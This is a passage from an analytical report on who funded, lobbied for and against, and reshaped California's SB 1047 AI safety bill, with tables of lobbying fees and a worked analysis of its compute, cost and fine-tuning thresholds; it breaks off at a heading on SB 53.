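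The group's early work was also different. Its California chapter made a podcast about discriminatory algorithms, a harm people were already experiencing, whereas SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes that had not yet happened. The group's volunteers also offered presentations on the risks of AI to high school teachers. Sneha Revanur, the group's founder, had worked on a congressional campaign and at universities.

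Money from donors concerned with catastrophic risk came later, mostly after the veto. The March On Foundation received the $50,000 from Tallinn's 2024 round on Encode Justice's behalf. This was about 3 percent of what the Action Fund was due in the same round. The main group of recommenders, which had strongly favored the Action Fund, recommended nothing for Encode Justice. The $50,000 came from the freedom group's recommendations and the average of everyone's estimates. The recommendations do not suggest that Tallinn's advisers saw Encode Justice as an important part of a campaign for the bill.

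The Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, announced a $250,000 grant to Encode in February 2025, four months after the veto. The institute's *Encode* (2025) describes the grant as general support for young people "mobilizing policymakers and the public". The money could have helped pay for later campaigns, including the one for SB 53, but the grant is poor evidence of who funded the work on SB 1047. Encode might still have shaped its positions to attract such a donor, but showing that would require separate evidence.

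The group now calls itself Encode and has a broader set of funders. Its *Donate* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute alongside the Heising-Simons Foundation, Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation, and several youth and technology funds. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from other employees of those AI companies and says it has received some from staff at all of them. As written, the policy would not exclude donations from investors in AI companies, such as Tallinn.

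Encode Justice's ties to effective altruism were therefore weak when the bill was introduced and have grown stronger since. Someone who looked only at its current donors would wrongly conclude that the stronger ties came before the bill.

### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action, the California arm of the Economic Security Project, has the least apparent connection to effective altruism of the bill's sponsors. Neither organization appears in the three lists of Tallinn's grants, which name more than 200 grants and include many groups that work on AI policy.

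That does not rule out money from other donors in the movement, or money that reached the group through a donor-advised fund. But the group's focus on market power, like the grant lists, suggests that the movement did not fund it. A group concerned only with preventing an AI catastrophe would have had little reason to press for uniform prices at computing clusters.

### The sponsors' part in drafting

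Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote that it owed "much of its specifics and support" to the three sponsors. This is useful evidence because he was defending the bill, and opponents could use the remark to argue that outside groups had written it. His account is also consistent with the Assembly staff's reference to the intent of "the author and sponsors".

However, Alexander had reasons to give the sponsors credit, and people who take part in a campaign often overestimate how much it mattered. He was a recommender in the main group of Tallinn's 2024 round, and that group recommended $1.5 million for the Action Fund. The announcement does not break the amount down by recommender, so his own view of the grant is unknown.

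Wiener had also encountered these ideas before he introduced the bill. According to a news report that Alexander quotes, he attended a series of salons in San Francisco in 2023 where researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI. He may have got the idea for a bill there and then turned to the sponsors for the details, or the sponsors may have brought him a proposal. The grant records would look much the same either way, because they show who had the money to help write a bill but not who wrote a particular clause.

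## What companies and investors spent against the bill

Google reported $10.7 million in California lobbying payments for July through September 2024, about four times what the Action Fund spent on all its work in 2023 and 2024. Most of Google's money paid for advertising against other bills. Excluding those advertisements, each AI company with a published total reported less than $1 million for the quarter, and that covered lobbying on many bills. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran a public campaign that was the most visible part of the opposition, but the campaign's cost has not been published.

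### Quarterly lobbying totals

The table covers four companies that lobbied while SB 1047 was before the legislature and the governor. The ceiling is the most a company could have spent on the bill out of its reported payments. The last column divides the ceiling evenly among the bills the company listed.

| Company | Period in 2024 | Total reported | Bills listed | Ceiling for SB 1047 | Even split |
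|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June | About $522,000 | – | About $522,000 | – |
| Google | July–September | $10.7 million | More than 30 | About $950,000 | Under $32,000 |
| Amazon | July–September | $918,000 | – | $918,000 | – |
| Meta | July–September | $366,000 | 30 | $366,000 | $12,200 |
| OpenAI | Full year | Nearly $140,000 | – | Nearly $140,000 | – |

LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* gives the totals for Google, Amazon and Meta, and Pleasanton Weekly gives OpenAI's. Meta's bill count comes from California Target Book, a website that compiles state lobbying filings. A complete total would have to include filings from Andreessen Horowitz and the trade association TechNet, which also opposed the bill.

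The upper limit on Google's spending against SB 1047 that summer excludes the $9.75 million it paid to two associations, because they spent nearly all of their budgets that quarter on advertising against the journalism bills. Google had a strong reason to spend heavily against those bills. Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his would have raised $500 million a year for news outlets. Google ended the dispute in August with a deal that included $55 million over five years for local newsrooms.

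The remaining $950,000 was still more than three times Google's quarterly average over the first two quarters, so the company may have stepped up its work on SB 1047 as well. CalMatters reported that Google spent some of its lobbying money fighting the bill. But Wiener, who wrote the bill and had little reason to play down the lobbying against it, told LAist that Google's effort in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company was more active online and on social media.

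Dividing a lobbying payment evenly among the bills it might have covered can badly misstate what was spent on each. The Computer and Communications Industry Association used Google's $7 million payment for advertisements about journalism, but it listed 25 bills for the quarter, including SB 1047 and one of the journalism bills. An even split would attribute $280,000 of the payment to SB 1047. Later press summaries have also blurred the distinction between spending on SB 1047 and spending on the journalism bills. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) describes the roughly $10 million that Google spent in 2024 as money "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism", which could easily lead readers to think that half of it went toward SB 1047.

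OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 drew a lot of attention, but the company reported spending little on lobbying in California. It hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers AI bills could set a new code of conduct*, and its lobbying spending for the whole year was only slightly more than the Action Fund paid its senior policy counsel. All organizations together spent a record $545 million lobbying the state that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025).

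Meta listed SB 1047 in all three quarters, among 29 bills in the first, 34 in the second and 30 in the third. Meta also listed AB 3172, which would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, a Senate committee weakened that bill in ways that closely followed Meta's recommendations, and its author then shelved it. Meta's main business is social media, so it may well have put more effort into AB 3172 than into SB 1047.

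### Fees to lobbying firms

Reports from outside lobbying firms narrow the range. The next table shows what six clients paid in July through September to firms that listed SB 1047. The figures come from California Target Book, including its pages on two other bills, *SB 892* and *AB 1008*. The clients' own totals already include these fees.

| Client | Fees to firms that listed SB 1047 | Matters on each firm's list | Even split |
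|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (four firms) | $192,429 | 6 to 20 | About $20,500 |
| Chamber of Progress | $45,000 | 10 | $4,500 |
| Dropbox | $36,000 | 4 | $9,000 |
| Meta | $31,250 | 3 | About $10,400 |
| IBM | $28,000 | 3 | About $9,300 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |

These sums are modest for a bill that attracted international press coverage, and they exclude what companies spent on their own lobbyists.

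IBM's payment is the easiest to connect to SB 1047. Its firm lobbied the legislature on three bills but listed only SB 1047 for its lobbying of the governor's office. Meta's payment is harder to interpret. In the second quarter, Meta paid the same firm $52,083 to work on a social media bill and a set of privacy rules. In the third quarter, the firm added SB 1047 to the list, but its fee fell to $31,250.

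Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group, raised its payments to one lobbying firm from $15,000 in the second quarter to $45,000 in the third. The firm listed the same ten bills in both quarters. The increase could reflect a harder fight over SB 1047 or the end of the session, which is the busiest period for every bill. From January through September, Chamber of Progress paid a total of $100,000 to two firms that listed SB 1047.

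Amazon and Dropbox do not state a position on SB 1047 in these filings, so their fees can't simply be added to the opposition's total. The same is true of companies with no obvious stake in training the largest models, such as the education publisher Pearson, which paid a firm $42,000 in the third quarter for work on ten bills. Companies sometimes hire lobbyists to follow a bill and ask how it would affect them. Unusually, the California Land Title Association wrote "Oppose" next to SB 1047 in its list of bills.

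The lists are also unreliable. One of Amazon's lobbying firms described its work for October through December exactly as it had for the previous quarter, including lobbying on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed before the quarter began. The firm may have discussed what might replace the bill, or it may just have copied the old list. The social media company Snap listed SB 1047 in the first quarter but not in the next two.

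Most of these companies were also lobbying on AB 2930, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan about discrimination by AI systems. All four of Amazon's lobbying firms listed it, as did the firms working for IBM and the California Chamber of Commerce. Its original version covered AI used in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other sectors, so it would have affected far more businesses than SB 1047. KQED names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as opponents of both bills. Bauer-Kahan withdrew AB 2930 after a Senate committee limited it to employment. Some of the money that companies reported alongside SB 1047 was therefore probably spent on AB 2930, which many of them had more reason to fear.

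### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Associations representing the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from the time Wiener introduced it in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Startups and their investors became much more vocal around May and June. They had a lot at stake in California, where Bay Area AI startups had raised more than $27 billion the year before, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups.

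Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the investors' campaign. In June it published *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview with one of its general partners. Midha said the bill had "blindsided" startups and investors, and that legislators should have asked founders for their views. He also warned that other states would copy it. The interview wrongly describes the bill's compute test as 10^26 operations per second, a speed no computer in 2024 came close to. The bill counted the total operations used in training.

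Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also urged voters to lobby against the bill and hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which accuses the firm of misleading the public. The article is openly hostile to a16z, but the bill's text supports some of its main corrections to the firm's claims. The firm said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes named in the bill. The text at that time required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than practical certainty, and the final version required reasonable care. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar claim in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), saying that the bill sought to make developers guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms.

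a16z also argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that the requirement had never applied to derivative models outside the developer's control, and he amended the bill to make this explicit. The concern about open models still had some basis, because startups that would never train a covered model might depend on one that a larger company gave away, and liability could have made that company less willing to release it. Meta made this argument on its own behalf. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in a letter to legislators, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

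Y Combinator organized the startup founders' letter, which warned that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". Under early versions of the bill, people could be prosecuted, but only if they lied to the state in a sworn certification, a requirement that the August amendments removed.

Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated a network of AI companies. In his view, this made the opposition out of proportion to public opinion, since polls showed broad support for AI safety rules. Venture investors can do this easily because they already know the founders of their companies, who have reason to listen to someone whose money they need. But the founders also had their own reasons to worry, since they believed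 the bill could send them to jail. Supporters recruited signatories too, including more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

Andreessen Horowitz was open about its role. By December 2024, its general partner Martin Casado was saying that he no longer wanted venture capitalists to lead the discussion of AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, Fortune). This was effectively an admission that they had been leading it.

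### Who paid for the public campaign

Andreessen Horowitz published its own interview and made its own appeal to voters, so it presumably paid for both. Y Combinator is documented as having organized the founders' letter. No one has published what Y Combinator spent on it, but a signed letter costs little beyond staff time.

Trade associations paid for their own letters and lobbying. Chamber of Progress, which called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies", and the California Chamber of Commerce both get money from member companies. The share of their SB 1047 spending that came from Google or Meta is unknown.

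Several California members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it. Lovely says that Andreessen Horowitz encouraged senior politicians to criticize the bill, but there is no documented payment for any of the letters. Members of Congress have staff who can write a letter, and they hear from constituents in the technology industry even without a paid campaign.

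Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the bill in an opinion article for Fortune without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company, which was worth about $1 billion. Readers should have known about the investment. But investing in a company is different from paying for an article, and Li might have held the same opinion without the investment.

Nancy Pelosi then cited both Li and the members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter. Lovely argues that this laundered a16z's false claims through more reputable people. The chain of endorsements probably made the opposition look more independent than it was. But politicians routinely cite allies who agree with them, so the chain is weak evidence that one organization arranged it. If a16z did start it, the firm may have spent almost nothing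 on it.

### Contributions to legislators

Google gave $107,500 to 39 sitting legislators and Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis on September 13, 2024, an average of about $2,700 each, according to LAist. That was more than a third of the $301,800 in state campaign contributions that LAist counted for the company.

These contributions are poor evidence that Google bought votes on SB 1047, because both houses had finished voting on the bill two weeks earlier. Google could have been rewarding legislators or building goodwill for the next session, but it had reasons to do so that were unrelated to AI. One recipient was Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. She had carried a journalism bill that Google fought, and she then negotiated the deal that replaced it. The other $194,300 could be more relevant, since some of it may have reached legislators before the votes.

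No published study appears to relate contributions from Google or other opponents to votes on SB 1047. Such a study would need to include gifts from executives as well as companies, count only those made before each vote, and consider abstentions. It would also need to account for donors' tendency to support politicians who already agree with them, since a legislator who took Google's money and voted no might have voted no anyway. Without such a study, a list of Google's recipients can show whom the company wanted to help but not what it got in return.

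### Election spending after the veto

Some of the same investors and companies have since put far larger sums into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its first donors committed at least $100 million, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies. The donors it names are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

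Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, then gave the committee another $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that this left it with more than $51 million on hand in April 2026. That balance can't be added to the $100 million to get a total, because it is only what remained at the time and may include money from the original donors.

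Meta set up two committees of its own. One spends on California races, and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, opposes state AI laws across the country. The Tech Oversight Project accuses Mark Zuckerberg of using the company's money for his own political choices. Shareholders might object to that, but Meta also has an ordinary business interest in which AI laws states pass.

None of this money could have influenced SB 1047, which had already failed when the donors gave it, but it may matter a great deal to later bills. The $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz alone is about ten times what the Action Fund spent in 2024, when it reported no campaign activity. A legislator considering a similar bill now has to think about the next election as well as the lobbyists in the Capitol.

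Lobbying has grown too, although less sharply. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in California in 2025, and its filings mentioned generative AI and technology funding. That was well below its 2024 total but more than half of what it spent from 2005 through 2023 combined. OpenAI's spending rose only slightly, to just over $155,000. The legislature considered more than 50 bills regulating AI in the session that began in December 2024, so even companies with larger lobbying budgets may have spent less per bill.

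### The opponents and the sponsors compared

Payments to outside lobbyists offer the fairest available comparison. The Action Fund paid them $501,237 in 2024, about $125,000 a quarter, for work in both Sacramento and Washington. In the third quarter, Meta, IBM, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce together paid $119,250 to firms that listed SB 1047 among other matters. If that money was split evenly among the matters listed, about $27,000 went toward the bill. The Action Fund paid more than that if it spent at least a quarter of its quarterly average on SB 1047. The opponents' real total was higher, because it also included fees paid by others and the work of in-house lobbyists. Google's ceiling for the summer alone was nearly twice what the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists all year. The opponents also had far more money available. Andreessen Horowitz was a $43 billion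 firm, while the Action Fund raised $3.5 million in 2024. The opponents could therefore have outspent the sponsors many times over, but the records do not show that they did so on SB 1047.

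## How the thresholds were set and changed

Lobbying records show only what people spent on SB 1047. The successive versions of the bill are better evidence of what they got for their money, especially the thresholds, which set the levels of computing power and cost at which a developer's duties began. Wiener and an Assembly committee rewrote the thresholds several times between February and August 2024. Most of the changes helped startups, academics and people who adapt other companies' models. Every version would have covered companies training the most expensive models, and the figure of 10^26 operations never changed.

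A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually to adapt it to a particular task. It normally takes far less compute than the original training.

| Version (2024) | Models covered | Fine-tuning that ended the original developer's responsibility | Who could change the numbers |
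|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Over 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or similar performance or general capability | No amount | Legislature |
| April 8 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size | No amount | Legislature |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 25 percent of the original compute | Legislature |
| June 20 | Same as June 5 | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 (compute only) |
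| Final (August) | Same as June 5 | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 (compute only) |

### Where 10^26 came from

SB 1047's compute threshold came from federal policy. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted that SB 1047 used the same threshold. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster also matches the order's: a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. But the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent.

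The order required companies to report to the government, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to test their models and withhold dangerous ones. Wiener therefore used the order's reporting threshold to determine which companies the Attorney General could sue.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener said he had published a detailed outline of the bill in September 2023, a month before Biden signed his executive order. But the bill's 10^26 threshold matches the order's, so it is unlikely that donors or companies picked the figure in Sacramento to suit themselves. They may have influenced it in Washington, where seven large AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023 and the Action Fund had registered to lobby that September.

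Wiener justified the compute threshold to the Senate committee by saying that a model's average performance rises predictably with its training compute, although its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He said the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 FLOP and were not yet dangerous, but safety tests showed warning signs, so it was prudent to begin mandatory testing with the next generation.

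Senator Scott Wiener could have chosen a lower threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the European Union's was 10^25. At that level, the bill would have covered models already on the market. The bill's higher threshold spared every existing model, which mainly benefited the largest developers because they had trained the models between the two thresholds.

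The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to any measure based on size. It told the Senate committee that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill.

### From similar performance to $100 million

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. The bill's February version addressed this by also covering models that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. A further clause covered models that fell short on a particular standard test but had similar general capability.

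By late March, Wiener had dropped the clause on general capability and tied the comparison to the performance of a 2024 model. The April 8 version of the bill then removed the words "in 2024" from the compute test, where Senate staff said they had been left by mistake. If the words had stayed, a developer could have argued that the test applied only to models trained that year.

The similar-performance clause would have made the bill stricter over time. If developers halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year (an invented rate), a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, and the bill would cover it. By 2028, about 6 × 10^24 would be enough. Startups and universities that the bill would not have covered in 2024 could have come under it within a few years.

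A developer could have avoided most of the duties by showing that its model was no more capable than one already known to be safe. But it would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury, which a small company might reasonably have found frightening.

Senate staff also thought the clause was unclear, since it did not say who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify it. In his May 20 open letter, he wrote that he had since met many open-source developers, startup founders and academics, and was considering new definitions of covered models and derivative models, which are models built from someone else's. He also described covered models as "today costing over $100 million", a rough description of the bill's reach at the time, and the figure later became a legal test.

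Wiener announced the new test at a town hall soon afterwards, saying "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who represented the sponsor focused on market power, also said the definition was meant for very few companies, those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Wiener had already turned down advocacy groups that wanted to require developers to get a license to train the largest models.

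The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) deleted the similar-performance clause and added the cost test. A covered model now had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million.

The change helped anyone who would never spend $100 million on training a model. It did little for the largest developers, whose next models were likely to cost more than that, and it spared their smaller rivals the same compliance costs.

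Some supporters were dismayed. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill for what he called a severe weakening. He admitted that the practical effect might be small, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. Wiener's May letter supports part of this account, since he was considering changes after a wave of online criticism that he called partly inaccurate. But he also wrote that some people had raised good-faith concerns about smaller developers and academics. The Senate committee's staff had also criticized the old clause.

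The investors still objected after the change. Y Combinator and the startup founders welcomed the amendments in their letter but still called the threshold "problematic", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him the bill would still create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry.

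### How cheaper computing would have narrowed the bill

Whether a model met the cost test depended on the price of computing power. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip of 2024. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

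The bill covered only models that met both its compute and cost tests, so whether it would cover this model depends on the price of chip time. The run would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, but only $69 million at $1. The cost would reach the threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Covered? | Compute above which a model was covered |
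|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | No | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | No | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

Below $1.44 per chip-hour, the 10^26 figure has no effect, and the threshold is the amount of compute that $100 million buys. That amount doubles each time the price halves. A faster chip at the same hourly price also raises it.

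The assumption about chip speed is slightly optimistic. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 31 million chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At that speed, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $162 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the break-even price would be $1.23.

Computing prices may already have been low enough in June 2024 for some models above 10^26 FLOP to escape the bill. Mowshowitz cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. If the lower estimate was right, the 10^26 figure had no effect from the day the cost test appeared in the bill.

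As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have let a startup train larger models without being covered. With $90 million, it could have trained a model with about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 an hour, or 2.6 × 10^26 at 50 cents, and the bill would have covered neither. A company spending $1 billion would have remained covered at every price in the table.

Mowshowitz wasn't too worried about this because someone else would already have trained a larger model by the time a cheap one reached a given level. That is reassuring if the danger comes mainly from new abilities that no one has tested, but less so if it comes from misuse, because a large company's safeguards don't stop anyone from misusing an equally capable model made by a smaller company.

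The bill based the cost of training on average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips or got a bulk discount couldn't use its own lower costs to stay under the $100 million threshold. But the developer made the assessment itself, as long as it was reasonable. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $104 million at $1.50 an hour and $97 million at $1.40, so a developer near the threshold might have avoided it by choosing a different but defensible price estimate. The threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

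### Models near the threshold

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP by July 2024. It estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest at the time, had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour and the speed assumed above, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $69 million and Llama 3.1 405B about $53 million, so neither would have met the compute or the cost threshold.

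The Assembly privacy committee told legislators in June that the threshold was about ten times the compute used for any existing model. If the estimate for Gemini Ultra is right, the threshold was only twice the compute used for that model, and the bill would have applied to someone much sooner. Foley & Lardner expected models to pass 10^26 within a year.

The first model widely thought to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that its training used four to five times 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, that would have cost more than $500 million, so the bill would have covered it. Musk had supported the bill in August 2024. The strongest models of 2026 have probably passed 10^26 FLOP too, but their developers rarely publish the figures needed to check.

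### Responsibility for fine-tuned models

Until June 2024, the bill treated any modified copy of a covered model as a derivative, however extensive the changes, and the original developer had to guard against harm from these copies. This was a serious problem for Meta, which let people download its models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that Meta probably could not stop people from using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

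Startups that built on such models also had a stake in this. Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener promised to change the rule. Under his June 5 change, anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of its original compute took over responsibility for it from the developer.

Meta and other companies that released their models had the most to gain from the change, but it wasn't only a concession to industry. Mowshowitz, who wanted a stronger bill, had suggested a similar rule and called it a "big improvement".

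Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This was 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. Developers of the largest models would therefore have stopped being responsible for a fine-tuned version after less fine-tuning than under the percentage rule. They would also no longer have had to give people who fine-tuned their models enough information to calculate 25 percent of the original compute, which could have revealed the total.

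The committee's staff doubted that a limit this high made sense. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Under such a limit, the original developer would have been responsible for changes that anyone could make cheaply and that it might not be able to prevent. The committee kept the limit but created a way to revise it.

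### Who could revise the numbers

The committee wanted adjustable compute thresholds because it thought 10^26 FLOP could prove too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and create too much paperwork for the regulator. The committee's June amendments let the new Frontier Model Division change the training and fine-tuning thresholds starting in 2027. The division would have to consider scientific evidence, national and international standards, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community.

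In the August amendments, the California Legislature abolished the division and gave this power to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. The Commerce Department could similarly adjust the threshold in Biden's order, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

But only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from the adjustment for inflation. The committee warned that legislators might have to act if the cost of training a dangerous model fell below $100 million.

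This limited the agency's power to extend the bill to more models. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even if the agency had lowered the training threshold to 5 × 10^25, the bill would have reached only models above 7.2 × 10^25. At $1 an hour, lowering the threshold would have had no effect. As prices fell, the agency would have become less able to widen the bill, but it could still have exempted more developers by raising the threshold.

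### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

The best-documented request for changes is Anthropic's July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and might or might not if they made only some. It accepted the initial thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. Most of its requests concerned what covered developers would have to do and when the state could punish them.

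The table compares the main requests with the bill's final text (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and with Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, so the overview is a sponsor's account of the changes.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
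| Thresholds | Let the agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it | Agency could do either |
| | Shift responsibility after fine-tuning worth $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Added a $10 million minimum and kept 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Liability and enforcement | Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented safety protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited most penalties to harm or imminent threats |
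| | Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| | Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some duties moved to an existing agency |
| | Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| | Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Kept at 72 hours |
| Other duties | Remove uniform pricing | Adopted |
| | Remove identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Rejected |
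| | Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

In an August 21 letter, Anthropic (2024) cautiously supported the amended bill and described it as halfway between the company's proposal and the original bill.

The $10 million figure is the clearest sign of Anthropic's influence on the thresholds. It appeared in the company's letter and then, about three weeks later, in the amendments. The other changes are harder to attribute because several groups wanted them. Y Combinator had complained about the risk of prison, and Calvin says that both startups and larger companies objected to uniform pricing. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) singles out Anthropic's feedback but also quotes Wiener saying he had made adjustments for the open-source community.

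Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open-source software and models, also wrote to Wiener on August 8 to ask for changes that would prevent harm to open-source work. Calvin presents the $10 million minimum as protection for open-source developers. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower the limit.

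The $10 million minimum would have changed nothing at 2024 prices. On the assumptions used above, reaching the compute limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour. The minimum would have mattered only if prices fell below about 48 cents an hour, or if the agency cut the compute limit sharply after 2026, in which case it would have protected small developers.

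Under Anthropic's 10 percent rule, responsibility for a model costing $139 million would have shifted to the company fine-tuning it after $14 million of fine-tuning, much sooner than under the final bill at $2 an hour. For a $1 billion model, it would have shifted only after $100 million, much later than under the final bill. Anthropic's version would therefore have been better than the final bill for companies that fine-tuned the most expensive models and worse for those that fine-tuned cheaper ones.

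The $10 million test also introduced what looks like a drafting error. The final definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of this kind. A company such as Meta might have argued that it was not responsible for the copies people were most likely to make. A court might well have rejected that argument, since other clauses required developers to assess the risks of later modifications and to guard against unsafe ones.

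The changes to liability and enforcement benefited different companies than most of the threshold changes did. Weaker penalties and the loss of the Frontier Model Division helped developers of covered models a lot, but did little for a startup that never trained one. The bill now exposed those developers to less risk of a lawsuit before any harm occurred, and it no longer created a dedicated regulator. Large companies therefore shaped the bill to their advantage in August, mainly by reducing their exposure to liability and enforcement. They also accepted some new burdens, including publishing redacted safety protocols, which Anthropic had proposed, and undergoing audits under binding state rules.

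### What SB 53 kept

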